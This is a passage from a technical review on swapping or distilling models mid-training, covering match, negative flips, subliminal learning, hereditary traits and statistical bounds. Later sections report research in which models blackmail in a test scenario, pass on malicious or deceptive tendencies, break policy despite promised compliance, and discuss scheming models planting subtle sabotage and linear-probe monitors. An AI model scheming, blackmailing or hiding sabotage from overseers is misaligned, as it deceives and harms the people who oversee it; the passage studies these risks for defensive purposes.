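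Several methods did well until the imitation ended. Kickstarting then lost performance, severely in one setting, and a method based on recorded demonstrations collapsed. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that a mixture of imitation and reward had produced action values inconsistent with those that reward alone would teach. The way they convert values into a policy makes this possible:

S(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

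Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all available actions b. Adding 5 to every action's value in a situation leaves the probabilities unchanged. A student can therefore match its teacher's policy exactly but still have wrong reward predictions, which its next updates depend on.

"Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning" introduces QDagger, which first trains the student on the teacher's stored data with both imitation and reward losses. The student then trains on its own experience while the imitation loss fades. QDagger was the only method tested that surpassed the teacher within 10 million frames, doing so in 75% of runs.

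They also used QDagger to change both the architecture and the learning algorithm, with mixed results after training resumed. On Atari, a 15-layer successor passed its three-layer predecessor within 5 million frames. Throughout the 50-million-frame run, it also stayed ahead of an identical network trained from scratch, which needed another 50 million frames to catch up. On a task in which a simulated humanoid learns to run, the successor's lead over a network trained from scratch lasted about 10 million steps, after which the two performed similarly.

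The third task was to steer high-altitude balloons in a simulator. The predecessor had first trained for 40 days on a different simulator that covered a larger region. One successor matched the predecessor and another surpassed it, while no agent trained from scratch reached its level. But continuing to train the predecessor's weights produced a better agent than either successor. Agarwal and colleagues think the earlier, broader training explains this. If so, the old weights held useful information that imitation in the new simulator did not transfer.

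Knowing that a student matched its predecessor's score would not have been enough to predict these outcomes. On Atari, two teachers with similar scores but different training histories produced students that performed differently. The researchers conclude that a student's later performance depends on its teacher's behavior as well as its teacher's score.

### Bringing back an earlier checkpoint

In language models, a developer can use an old checkpoint to restore behaviour that later training has damaged. The current network keeps its weights, and the checkpoint serves only as a teacher. Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the company's internal documents, then tested this method on it.

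| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

The distillation used general chat prompts unrelated to the documents. It recovered four of the six points that the 70/30 model had lost on instruction following, and the model's knowledge of the documents also improved. The choice of prompts was essential because the developer wanted the new model to match the original on general chat but not on the documents. The original could answer only 18% of the questions about the documents, so matching it on those too could have erased what the new model had learned.

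Ordinary fine-tuning may not preserve a match. When researchers at Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on its own answers, its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate, even though its output already matched the training data on average. They suggest that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's full range of answers, so training on it shifts the model, and the remaining stored answers no longer match what the model would write. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student keeps writing new answers and the teacher stays fixed. The lab proposes alternating indefinitely between fine-tuning on new material and distillation to restore earlier behavior.

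Some large developers use similar methods between stages of post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model. *GLM-5* (2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a 744-billion-parameter model that went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then agentic tasks, then general use. The developers used earlier checkpoints as teachers to keep the model from forgetting skills. According to Zhang, this distillation uses one answer per question instead of a group of answers.

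*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that some reinforcement learning made the model's answers less varied and its reasoning shorter, which could hurt mathematics, and that training on human preferences could weaken instruction following. The developers chose the best-scoring checkpoint in each benchmark category as the teacher for that category. No single checkpoint was best in all of them, so a perfect copy of any one would have been worse than another checkpoint in at least one category.

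*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures the benefit over five successive training stages. Training the model to stay close to its previous version on earlier material raised its final average score by 3.80 points compared with training on each stage in turn. The gain was 9.36 points on safety and between 2.5 and 3.2 points on logic, mathematics and code. There was no gain on instruction following, the newest skill.

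Some of the apparent forgetting was superficial. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, score changes mainly reflected whether the model wrote its answer on a line the grading program could read, so a model could lose or regain points without much change in its reasoning.

### Converting part of the architecture

A language model's attention layers determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In standard attention, computation grows with the square of the text's length, so developers sometimes convert a trained model to a kind of attention that needs less. The GLM-5 team compared several conversions on RULER, a long-text benchmark, with inputs of 128,000 tokens. In the first two rows of the table, half the layers are limited to a window of 4,096 tokens. In the last row, a small added component called an indexer selects which earlier tokens to use.

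| Conversion | Original model | Before full retraining | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows in every other layer | 75.3 | 6.5 | 44.9 |
| Windows in layers chosen by search | 75.3 | 54.0 | 69.6 |
| Indexer selects tokens | 79.2 | 71.4 | 78.9 |

The window conversions had 190 billion tokens of further training. For the indexer, the developers first trained only the new component for 1,000 steps, which produced the 71.4. They then trained the whole model on 150 billion tokens. Further training recovered most of the loss in all three cases, but the model with windows in every other layer still finished 30 points below the original.

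The developers used the indexer for GLM-5 itself, with only 20 billion tokens of adaptation after the initial stage. On tests with 128,000-token inputs, the converted base model scored 86.0 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, up from 79.7. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, its score fell from 66.3 to 63.0. That drop appears to conflict with the claim in *GLM-5* that the conversion is "lossless by construction".

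The team then fine-tuned the original and converted models on the same data, and the two tied on training loss and on benchmarks. This is direct evidence about later updates, since both models received the same further training. The case is favourable, though, because the converted model started from the original's weights instead of learning to imitate it from scratch. Models that tie on benchmarks can also disagree on individual questions.

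In *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) made more drastic conversions. They replaced a network's layers one at a time, trained the new layers to produce internal activations similar to those of the old layers, then trained the finished network on its task. In one experiment they replaced the attention layers of GPT-2, an early language model, with recurrent layers, which read text one token at a time. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), rose from 37.5 to 50.6. The same recurrent design trained with equal computation but without the matching stage had a perplexity of 119.4.

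Much of the benefit of matching remained even when the original network had never been trained. Matching the activations of an untrained GPT-2 gave a final perplexity of 58.3. In a similar conversion of an image classifier, accuracy was 62.1% with a trained original, 60.9% with an untrained one and 40.0% without matching. In these experiments, the matching stage mainly gave the new network a better starting point and transferred relatively little of what the old one had learned. Networks with the same architecture and training data ended with very different results, which shows how much the starting point can matter.

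### How much does later training recover?

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) replaced components at different points in otherwise identical runs to find out how the timing of a swap affects the result. Their language model had 124 million parameters and trained for 5,000 updates. They took a quarter of its attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and fixed each one's attention pattern at its average over a sample of texts. The rest of the model kept its weights and optimizer memory, so this was a much milder change than replacing the whole network.

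A swap a quarter of the way through the run immediately raised perplexity by 2.72%. At the end of the run, the immediate increase was 7.99%. Further training recovered most of the loss if there was enough of it. Swaps made between 25% and 60% of the way through left the finished model 0.66–0.72% worse than one with no swap. The penalty was 0.94% for a swap at 75% and 8.17% for a swap after the last update, when no training remained. (The last figure differs from the immediate 7.99% because the researchers measured the two on different text.)

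The successor recovered quickly at first, but not fully. In the run with the earliest swap, the gap in training loss was 0.0061 nats after 200 further updates and 0.0062 at the end. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the fixed heads could no longer adapt their attention to the text, and more training would not restore that flexibility.

A closer match to the predecessor at the swap did not guarantee a better final model. Li and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which heads to fix. Fixing the first set of heads immediately raised perplexity by 4.14%, and fixing the second raised it by 5.09%. After 2,500 more updates, the first set had the larger remaining increase, 0.79% compared with 0.67%. This difference is small and comes from one training run per rule.

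A smoother swap can also speed up recovery without changing the model's final accuracy. In *Deterministic Continuous Replacement*, Bradbury, Kasanagottu and colleagues (2025) replaced attention layers in a small image classifier with randomly initialised ones. They blended the two layers' outputs as αT + (1 − α)S, where T is the old layer's output and S the new one's, and reduced α from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training. The classifier recovered sooner than with the alternatives they tested, including switching between old and new layers at random. Final accuracy was about 78–80% for all the methods, but the researchers ran each method only once, so small differences would be hard to detect.

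Li and colleagues also trained their finished models on a new task, recalling values paired with keys earlier in the text. Before this extra training, the model with a quarter of its heads fixed had a perplexity within 1% of the ordinary model's. After training on texts with eight pairs, both models answered 99.6% of those questions correctly. With 16 pairs, which neither had trained on, the model with fixed heads scored 81% and the ordinary model 72%. The similar perplexities beforehand and identical scores on the trained task did not show this difference, which may be partly due to the models' different architectures and not only their weights.

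## How far does the match extend in practice?

A successor can match its predecessor well on the probe contexts but less well elsewhere. Even on tested inputs, the two models can get similar scores while giving different answers.

### Equal accuracy and agreement

Suppose the predecessor answers 9,000 of 10,000 prompts correctly and the successor answers 9,200 correctly, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. Suppose also that the successor gets 450 prompts wrong that the predecessor got right. These are negative flips, and their rate is 450 / 9,000 = 5%. To reach 9,200, the successor must have corrected 650 of the predecessor's 1,000 errors. Exactly one model is right on 450 + 650 = 1,100 prompts, so the models agree on at most 89% of prompts. They agree on fewer if they give different wrong answers to some of the 350 prompts that both get wrong.

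The two models would agree on some prompts even without distillation. If their errors were unrelated, the successor's 8% error rate would produce about 720 negative flips instead of 450. But networks trained separately on similar data tend to fail on the same prompts, so a count below 720 doesn't show that distillation worked. A developer has to compare the successor with a similar model that wasn't trained on the predecessor's outputs to show that.

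### How closely students copy their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how often student and teacher image classifiers chose the same label for test images. A small network that reads handwritten digits agreed with a teacher of the same design over 99% of the time. A larger network that sorts photographs into 100 classes agreed with a teacher of identical architecture less than 80% of the time, even with the most training images the researchers tried. In related tests, students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

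The student could in principle have copied the teacher perfectly by ending up with the same weights. To find out why this didn't happen, Stanton and colleagues started students from mixtures of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the students still disagreed with the teacher substantially, even on the images used for matching. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Students therefore matched the teacher almost perfectly only when they started fairly close to its weights, and a successor with fresh weights starts far away. Longer training helped a little, raising agreement on the matching images from 79% after 300 passes over the data to 83% after 5,000.

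Adding more varied images made the teacher harder to match on the training data but improved agreement on new images. Under the heaviest set of distortions, such as rotations and colour changes, a student agreed with a teacher of the same design on only 60% of the images it had trained on. Yet these distortions led to better agreement on test images than some milder ones did, even though students trained with the milder ones matched the teacher more closely on the training images. Agreement on the contexts used for matching is therefore a poor guide to agreement elsewhere, which is why developers keep some contexts out of training.

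Later work partly revises these findings. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports that students never fully matched their teachers, but finds that on small datasets, students that agreed more with the teacher gained more from distillation. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in physics experiments. Distillation lowered the KL divergence from teacher to student in all 30 pairs tested, by more than half on average. Students also took on some of their teachers' mistakes, including on groups of jets where a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher.

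Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models to separate copying from the other effects of distillation. They compared each student with a control model that had the same starting weights and training data but no teacher. On TinyImageNet, an image benchmark, the control chose a different label from the teacher on 15.3% of test images and the student did on 15.1%, so distillation had transferred almost nothing specific to that teacher.

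The teacher had classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, so copying it was almost the same as training on the true labels, as it had been for Igl and colleagues' students. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the teacher on distorted images instead, its training accuracy fell to 84% and the student picked up much more from it. The distilled student's predictions then differed from the teacher's on 13.6% of test images, compared with 19.6% for the model trained without a teacher.

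Most of the added agreement was on test images that the teacher got wrong, where agreement rose by about 12 percentage points, far more than on images it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as a safety problem. Part of the imbalance is expected, because a separately trained model already matches most of the teacher's correct answers, which leaves less room for agreement to rise there. The finding matters most to a developer who hopes a replacement will learn a faulty predecessor's skills without its faults.

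Language models show a similar gap between accuracy and agreement. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a student can be accurate without agreeing closely with its teacher. A position paper, *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), argues that developers should treat distillation as lossy and report the losses that matter for a model's intended use, not just how much of the teacher's score the student kept.

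### Answers that get worse

Ordinary updates to language models produce many negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases from four families of open models. Asked to name the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the benchmark's answer, the blue whale, but the newer Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in the five updates the paper concentrated on. Yet on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems its predecessor had solved. Developers did not train the new models to imitate the old ones, so these figures show what can happen when nobody tries to preserve individual answers.

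Sheng and Lu then looked for a signal that would predict which correct answers would become wrong after the update. They scored each signal by how often it ranked an answer that became wrong as riskier than one that stayed correct, with both chosen at random, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new model's own confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On code and harder mathematics, measures of how far the update had changed the probabilities of the generated text added useful information more often, but which measure helped depended on the update. Combining several measures rarely beat the best single one.

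Those scores depend on already knowing which of the old model's answers were right. Without that knowledge, confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three cases they highlight, this fixed some regressions but also lost correct new answers, and only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. A developer mid-run still has the predecessor and can compare the two models directly on any prompt, so prediction matters for the prompts that nobody has thought to compare.

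Distillation can target negative flips directly. Focal distillation, a method from 2021, copies the old model's predictions only where they are correct. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, extended it to classifiers that have to learn additional classes. Their student learns from the correct predictions of two teachers, the old model and a new one trained independently on all the classes. During training, the researchers also add a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes, so the student must learn to recognise the old classes by a wider margin. They remove the bonus when training ends.

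On ImageNet, a large image benchmark, an ordinary update changed the model's answers from right to wrong on 9.15% of images. Earlier methods reduced this to between 7.2% and 9.1%, and Ricci and colleagues' best version reduced it to 6.0%. These figures appear to be shares of all test images from the old classes. As shares of the images the old model got right, they would be about a third higher. Another version of the method made fewer errors on the old classes than the old model did (24.7% compared with 25.6%), but its answers still went from right to wrong on 6.1% of images.

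Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) developed *MUSCLE*, which trains a small adapter to keep a new version of a language model compatible with the old one. They reported up to 40% fewer negative flips (answers the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Such methods protect the predecessor's correct answers and let the successor change the rest. This is a sensible goal for a product update, but it is looser than behavioural match. Methods that copy only correct answers also require knowing which answers are correct.

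### Swapping an agent's model without distillation

Developers of AI agents often replace the underlying model without training the new one to imitate the old one. They load the same persona, memories and rules into the new model and expect the agent to behave as before. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in 5,760 runs with three open models from different companies: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

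Each run put an agent in a workplace scenario from one of 12 regulated fields. The researchers asked how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a decision to make, then challenged the decision. There were 96 test items, which varied the kind of pressure and how firmly the instructions demanded compliance. Every model faced each item five times under four conditions:

- with the persona and memories
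- with the same persona and memories in a fresh session
- without them
- with an added note that the underlying model had changed but the agent's identity had not

With the persona and memories loaded, Gemma's final decision complied with policy in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek's in 94.5% and GLM's in 93.8%. Repeating the test in a fresh session changed each rate by less than one percentage point. Replacing GLM with Gemma raised compliance by 3.3 points (95% interval 0.7 to 6.2), and replacing DeepSeek with Gemma raised it by 2.5 points (0.1 to 5.3). The 0.7-point difference between GLM and DeepSeek could easily be chance.

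Kang and colleagues' data doesn't fully support their conclusion that an agent keeps its identity in some swaps and loses it in others. The interval for GLM and DeepSeek runs from −1.8 to 3.5, so it doesn't rule out a change as large as the one between DeepSeek and Gemma. The interval for DeepSeek and Gemma barely excludes zero, and the researchers didn't correct for testing several pairs. They also compared overall rates, but two agents that each comply about 94% of the time may break the rules in different scenarios.

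The study is still useful as a baseline. Three unrelated models had compliance rates within about three points of one another without any distillation, so a gap of three points or less between a distilled successor and its predecessor does not show that the successor copied anything. To show copying, the developer would need to compare the two models' decisions item by item.

The agents' stated intentions did not predict whether they would comply. In every run, all three models promised strong or absolute compliance, even when they went on to break the rules. The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models, and the note about identity had no clear effect on any model. A developer whose model will run with a persona or long instructions should therefore include them in the probe contexts.

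Agents can also look alike because a task leaves them little choice. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes from one of its measures any tool that every successful agent uses on a task. To cancel a flight, for instance, every agent has to call the cancellation tool, but only some check the reservation first. The paper also compares how agents order their tool calls and reuse the results. In a controlled distillation experiment, a combined score for these habits showed the student becoming more like its teacher and less like an unrelated model, whereas conventional similarity measures showed it becoming more like both. Any competent successor would match its predecessor's task success, so optional habits are better evidence of copying.

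### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transfer behaviour that has no visible connection with the probe contexts. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After discarding any output that was not a plain list, they fine-tuned the original model on the rest. This training raised the rate at which the model named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%. In another experiment, earlier training had made the teacher model malicious. A student trained on its number lists gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

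The effect generally failed to appear when teacher and student came from different base models. A theorem in the paper explains why a shared starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start from, and let θ₀ + εd be the teacher's parameters after its own training, where d is the direction of the change and ε is a small number. For any input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters at θ₀. To first order:

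- The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by εJd.
- One gradient step on half the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's parameters by ηεJᵀJd.
- The dot product of this change with the teacher's direction is ηε‖Jd‖², which is never negative.

When the student and teacher share a starting point, imitating the teacher on any input pushes the student in the direction the teacher moved, d, unless Jd is zero, and never pushes it away from d. If the teacher's training step increased its preference for owls, the student's step increases the student's preference for owls too, even on an input unrelated to animals. If they start from different points, the gap between their outputs also reflects all the differences between their initial networks, so there is no particular reason to expect the student's step to follow d.

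The theorem covers one small training step by a student that sees the teacher's full outputs, when the teacher has moved only slightly from their shared starting weights. It doesn't imply that the two models converge over long training. When Stanton and colleagues gave students their teacher's initial weights, the students agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students given random weights. A shared start can therefore help a particular trait pass from teacher to student without making the student a closer copy overall.

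Cloud, Le and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small digit-recognition network. They gave this network, the teacher, extra outputs that played no part in recognising digits, then trained a student to match only those outputs on images of random noise. A student with the teacher's starting weights learned to recognise more than half of real handwritten digits, though it had never trained on one. A student with different starting weights did not learn to do this.

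*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect in language models to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Excluding those tokens from training mostly stopped the transfer, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts were usually enough to suppress it. For a mid-run replacement, the risk therefore arises mainly when the successor starts from the same base model as its predecessor. Starting from fresh weights or an unrelated base should prevent this kind of transfer.

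### Hereditary traits

Traits can also pass between models that don't share a starting point. Researchers at Google DeepMind (2026) tested two Gemini models that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. These models scored much like the finished products on safety evaluations, so the researchers looked for the source of unwanted behaviour in the fine-tuning data. In a follow-up, they studied three "hereditary traits": distress when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong, disbelief that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

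To find where the traits came from, the Google DeepMind team took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers from different teachers. The student trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date and resorted to blackmail, but the one trained on the answers in Olmo's own data, which other companies' models had written, did neither. The prompts were the same, so the difference came from the answers. Distress, however, depended little on which model had written the answers.

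The researchers looked for examples that seemed to teach each behaviour, and found 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date and 540 where an answer involved role-play, which they suspected of encouraging blackmail. Deleting the date prompts had almost no effect on the student's confusion about the date, and deleting the role-play prompts had almost no effect on blackmail. Keeping the prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's did remove the trait in each case. Using Gemini's answers on just those prompts, with Olmo's everywhere else, was enough to produce it.

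A likely reason is that, if deletion leaves no example of how to handle dates, the student has to generalise from the remaining answers, which still reflect the teacher's habits. A replacement answer gives the student a different behaviour to learn. The researchers could not tell whether the student infers a whole character from the remaining answers or picks up milder versions of the behaviour that the filter missed. They think subliminal learning is unlikely because Flash and Pro started from different weights. The students also blackmailed more often than their teachers, which direct copying would not explain.

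Further experiments with open models gave similar results for teachers and students from different families:

| Trait | Teacher and student | Result after filtering | Result with replaced or added answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Gemma 3 to a Qwen3.5 base model | Distress remained, and a stricter filter that removed twice as many examples barely reduced it | Not tested |
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 to Nemotron 3 | 26%, the same as without filtering (about 5% before distillation) | 9% after another model rewrote the role-play answers |
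| False statements on topics censored in China | Qwen3.5 to a Llama 3.2 base model | About 35% of the facts tested (about 1% before distillation) | About 5% after adding 660 relevant prompts with honest answers |

In the censorship experiment, a classifier had flagged only four of the 20,000 training examples as sensitive, so the student must have learned the tendency from answers on other topics. Gemma 4's readiness to blackmail, however, did not transfer to a Qwen base model at all. In the distress experiment, removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma but left it just as distressed, so it was not merely imitating a model it knew from pretraining.

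Given these results, a developer who wants a successor without one of its predecessor's habits cannot rely on leaving the relevant topic out of the probe contexts. Including the topic with answers from a source that lacks the habit is more effective, but it means deliberately giving up the match on that topic.

### Could distillation leave scheming behind?

The most serious fault a predecessor could have is scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers whether a developer could transfer such a predecessor's abilities to a new model without also transferring the scheming. The developer would take a weaker model unlikely to be scheming, such as the original base model or a network with random weights, and train it on the predecessor's outputs.

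A student might learn the strong model's skills without its scheming because the developer has more control over the student's training data. When training the strong model, the developer had to use whatever tasks taught it most, even if some of them rewarded cheating. The strong model can then produce demonstrations on almost any set of tasks, so the developer can choose tasks where it behaves well and discard suspicious answers. If the scheming developed because training rewarded cheating, a student trained on demonstrations of the skills without the cheating might not develop it. Because copying takes little compute, the developer could also try several versions.

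Redwood Research also offers a more speculative reason for hope. A student trained only to predict what the strong model would write may end up imitating a range of possible characters, all of which would have behaved the same way on the training data. Some might scheme so clumsily that they get caught. Such a mixture would be less dangerous than a single schemer with a consistent plan, though a very accurate student might learn exactly which character it was imitating.

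Redwood Research acknowledges that the proposal could fail in several ways. Some bad answers may be too subtle to filter out, especially if the teacher planted them deliberately. The exact pattern of the teacher's outputs may carry enough information for the student to develop the same internal structure, even if no single answer is bad. Or training may favour scheming in any sufficiently capable model, in which case a new model would develop it again.

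The evidence on hereditary traits counts against relying on filters, because habits far less deliberate than scheming survived the removal of the most relevant examples, even in models that weren't trying to hide them. Replacing the answers worked better, but that requires a trusted model that can do the same tasks, and a developer with such a model would have less need for the suspect one. Subliminal learning is a particular concern if the student is the original base model, which is otherwise the cheapest choice. Lee and colleagues' result, in which a fresh student did not pick up its teacher's hidden Korean, is more encouraging, but the teacher had never used Korean in the outputs that the student copied. None of these experiments involved a model that schemed on its own initiative, so they show that traits can pass from teacher to student, but not whether scheming would.

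Redwood Research suggests trying to detect scheming during training if it does pass to the student. A student that starts out honest may understand hidden sabotage in its training data before that data makes it dishonest. Developers could question the student throughout training and try to leave the most suspicious examples until late. This works only if the student understands the sabotage before becoming dishonest, which nobody has shown.

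### Do tools fitted to the old model still work?

Developers also monitor models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, for example to detect harmful requests. (They are unrelated to probe contexts, which are inputs.) Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe fitted to one model still works on a model derived from it. He trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's own chat model.

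The probes kept working on the successors. Their accuracy is again a ranking score, the probability that a probe rates a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. It was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors, although training had rotated the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees. The rotation alone would have left the probes used on the distilled models with 82% to 86% of the available separation between the two groups. They kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore.

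A probe that still ranks prompts well may need a new alarm threshold. On a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the probes raised false alarms on 29% to 42% of prompts when applied to the base models, and on 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models at the same threshold.

All these successors started from the base model's weights and kept its architecture, so the result covers only the mildest kind of replacement. In a network with fresh weights, there is no reason to expect the activation in a given position to mean what it meant in the predecessor, and a network of a different width may not produce the number of activations the probe takes as input. Tsatsos cites earlier work by Anthropic on models with planted hidden behaviour, in which a direction that revealed the behaviour carried over between models with the same base but not to models with a different one.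 After a replacement with fresh weights, a developer can reuse the labelled prompts but should expect to fit the probe again.

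## What does agreement on sampled contexts prove?

Suppose a developer compares a successor with its predecessor on 10,000 held-out probe contexts and finds no disagreement. That result limits how often the two models can disagree on other contexts of the same kind, but the limit is looser than a perfect score suggests and depends on conditions that are easy to break. It also applies only to the models' current behavior, before any further training.

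### No disagreements in n contexts

The test needs a yes-or-no result for each context. Language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so even a perfect copy would often write something different from the original. A developer can avoid this by having both models always pick their most likely token and counting a disagreement whenever their answers differ.

Let p be the probability that the models disagree on a random context from the probe distribution. The probability that they agree on n independent contexts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% limit:

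(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the models' true disagreement rate were higher than 3/n, they would have had less than a 5% chance of agreeing on all n sampled contexts. With n = 10,000, that limit is 0.03%, so the test cannot rule out about 3,000 disagreements if the successor goes on to handle ten million contexts. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million contexts without a disagreement. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advise surgeons to remember the same rule when they read about a complication rate of zero or have one themselves.

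The limit rises slowly with the number of disagreements. In a sample of 10,000 contexts, one disagreement raises it to 0.047% and ten raise it to 0.17%.

### Limits on the average gap

Real successors often disagree with their predecessors far more than this, as Stanton and colleagues' image classifiers did. The developer may then want a limit on the average size of the gap. Hoeffding's inequality provides one for any measure with a fixed range, such as total variation, which runs from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent contexts:

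true average ≤ sample average + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 contexts and δ = 0.05, the added margin is 0.012, so a measured average of 0.020 gives an upper limit of 0.032. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many contexts. Bounds that also use the sample variance can give a smaller margin when the total variation differs little between contexts. With a standard deviation of 0.01, a standard bound of this type gives a margin of about 0.001 for the same 10,000 contexts.

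KL divergence has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly. If one answer in 100,000 had a divergence of 1,000 nats, such answers would add 0.01 nats to the true average, but a sample of 10,000 would contain none of them about 90% of the time. The developer can report total variation instead, or cap the divergence at a chosen value. Either way, an average of 0.02 could mean a slight difference everywhere or complete disagreement on 2% of contexts.

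### Which contexts count as a test

These limits assume that the developer settled on the successor before drawing the test contexts. They don't apply to the contexts used for matching, because the successor could have memorised the predecessor's outputs on them.

Testing several successors and keeping the best also weakens the result. Suppose 20 successors each disagree with the predecessor on 0.03% of contexts. Each has a 5% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 contexts, so if their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets one. The union bound corrects for this, even if the results are not independent. The probability that at least one of K limits is wrong is no more than the sum of their individual probabilities, so the developer replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ). With 20 successors, 3/n becomes 6/n and the Hoeffding margin rises from 0.012 to 0.017. Even 1,000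 successors raise the first limit only to 9.9/n. The developer has to include every successor they tested in K, even the discarded ones.

If a successor fails the test, the developer may train it further and test it again. If they learn only that it failed, and stop at the first pass, the union bound still works with K as the number of attempts. Every attempt before the last had the same result, so the results carry no information that could tailor the next successor to the test. If the developer reads the failed contexts and adds similar ones to the training data, the next successor depends on the test, and this bound no longer applies.

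Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that a developer can safely reuse test data adaptively after fixing a family of possible models with limited capacity (how many different patterns the family can fit), provided the pass marks are set without looking at the test data. Otherwise the developer needs fresh data or a reusable holdout, a method that restricts what each test reveals. The margin in their bound grows with the square root of capacity divided by the number of contexts, so if a network's capacity is in the millions, 10,000 contexts give no useful limit. Drawing fresh contexts is simpler, and the developer still has the predecessor to supply its answers.

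The contexts must also be independent. If 10,000 of them come from 100 long conversations, and the models tend to agree or disagree throughout a conversation, the effective sample size may be closer to 100. The limit would then be about 3% instead of 0.03%.

### When use differs from the test

A successor may encounter some kinds of context more often in use than in the test. If no context is more than c times as likely in use as in the probe distribution, the disagreement rate in use is at most c times the rate on the probe distribution, so the limit grows by a factor of c. Suppose programming questions make up 1% of the probe contexts and 20% of use, with the same mix of questions within each category. Then c is 20, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 0.6%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar result for models that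 learn single reasoning steps and must then chain them. The error on the chain is at most the single-step error multiplied by a coverage factor that includes the effect of the chain's length.

No finite c is large enough for contexts that the probe distribution never produces. The models could disagree on all of them without affecting the test. If such contexts make up 1% of use, the developer has to add one percentage point to the limit on disagreement for the other contexts. Subliminal learning shows how different tested and untested contexts can be, since comparing models on number lists would not reveal which animal they prefer.

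*MultiSTEVE-1s* describes agents that follow instructions in the video game Minecraft. The agents were similarly capable on tasks like those in their training, but in one setting outside that range, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. Agents that differed by a single flipped bit ended up behaving nearly as differently as agents with different random starting weights and data.

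Once reinforcement learning resumes, the contexts shift as the policy changes, so a value of c that held at the swap may soon be too small, even if the two models would still agree on the original contexts.

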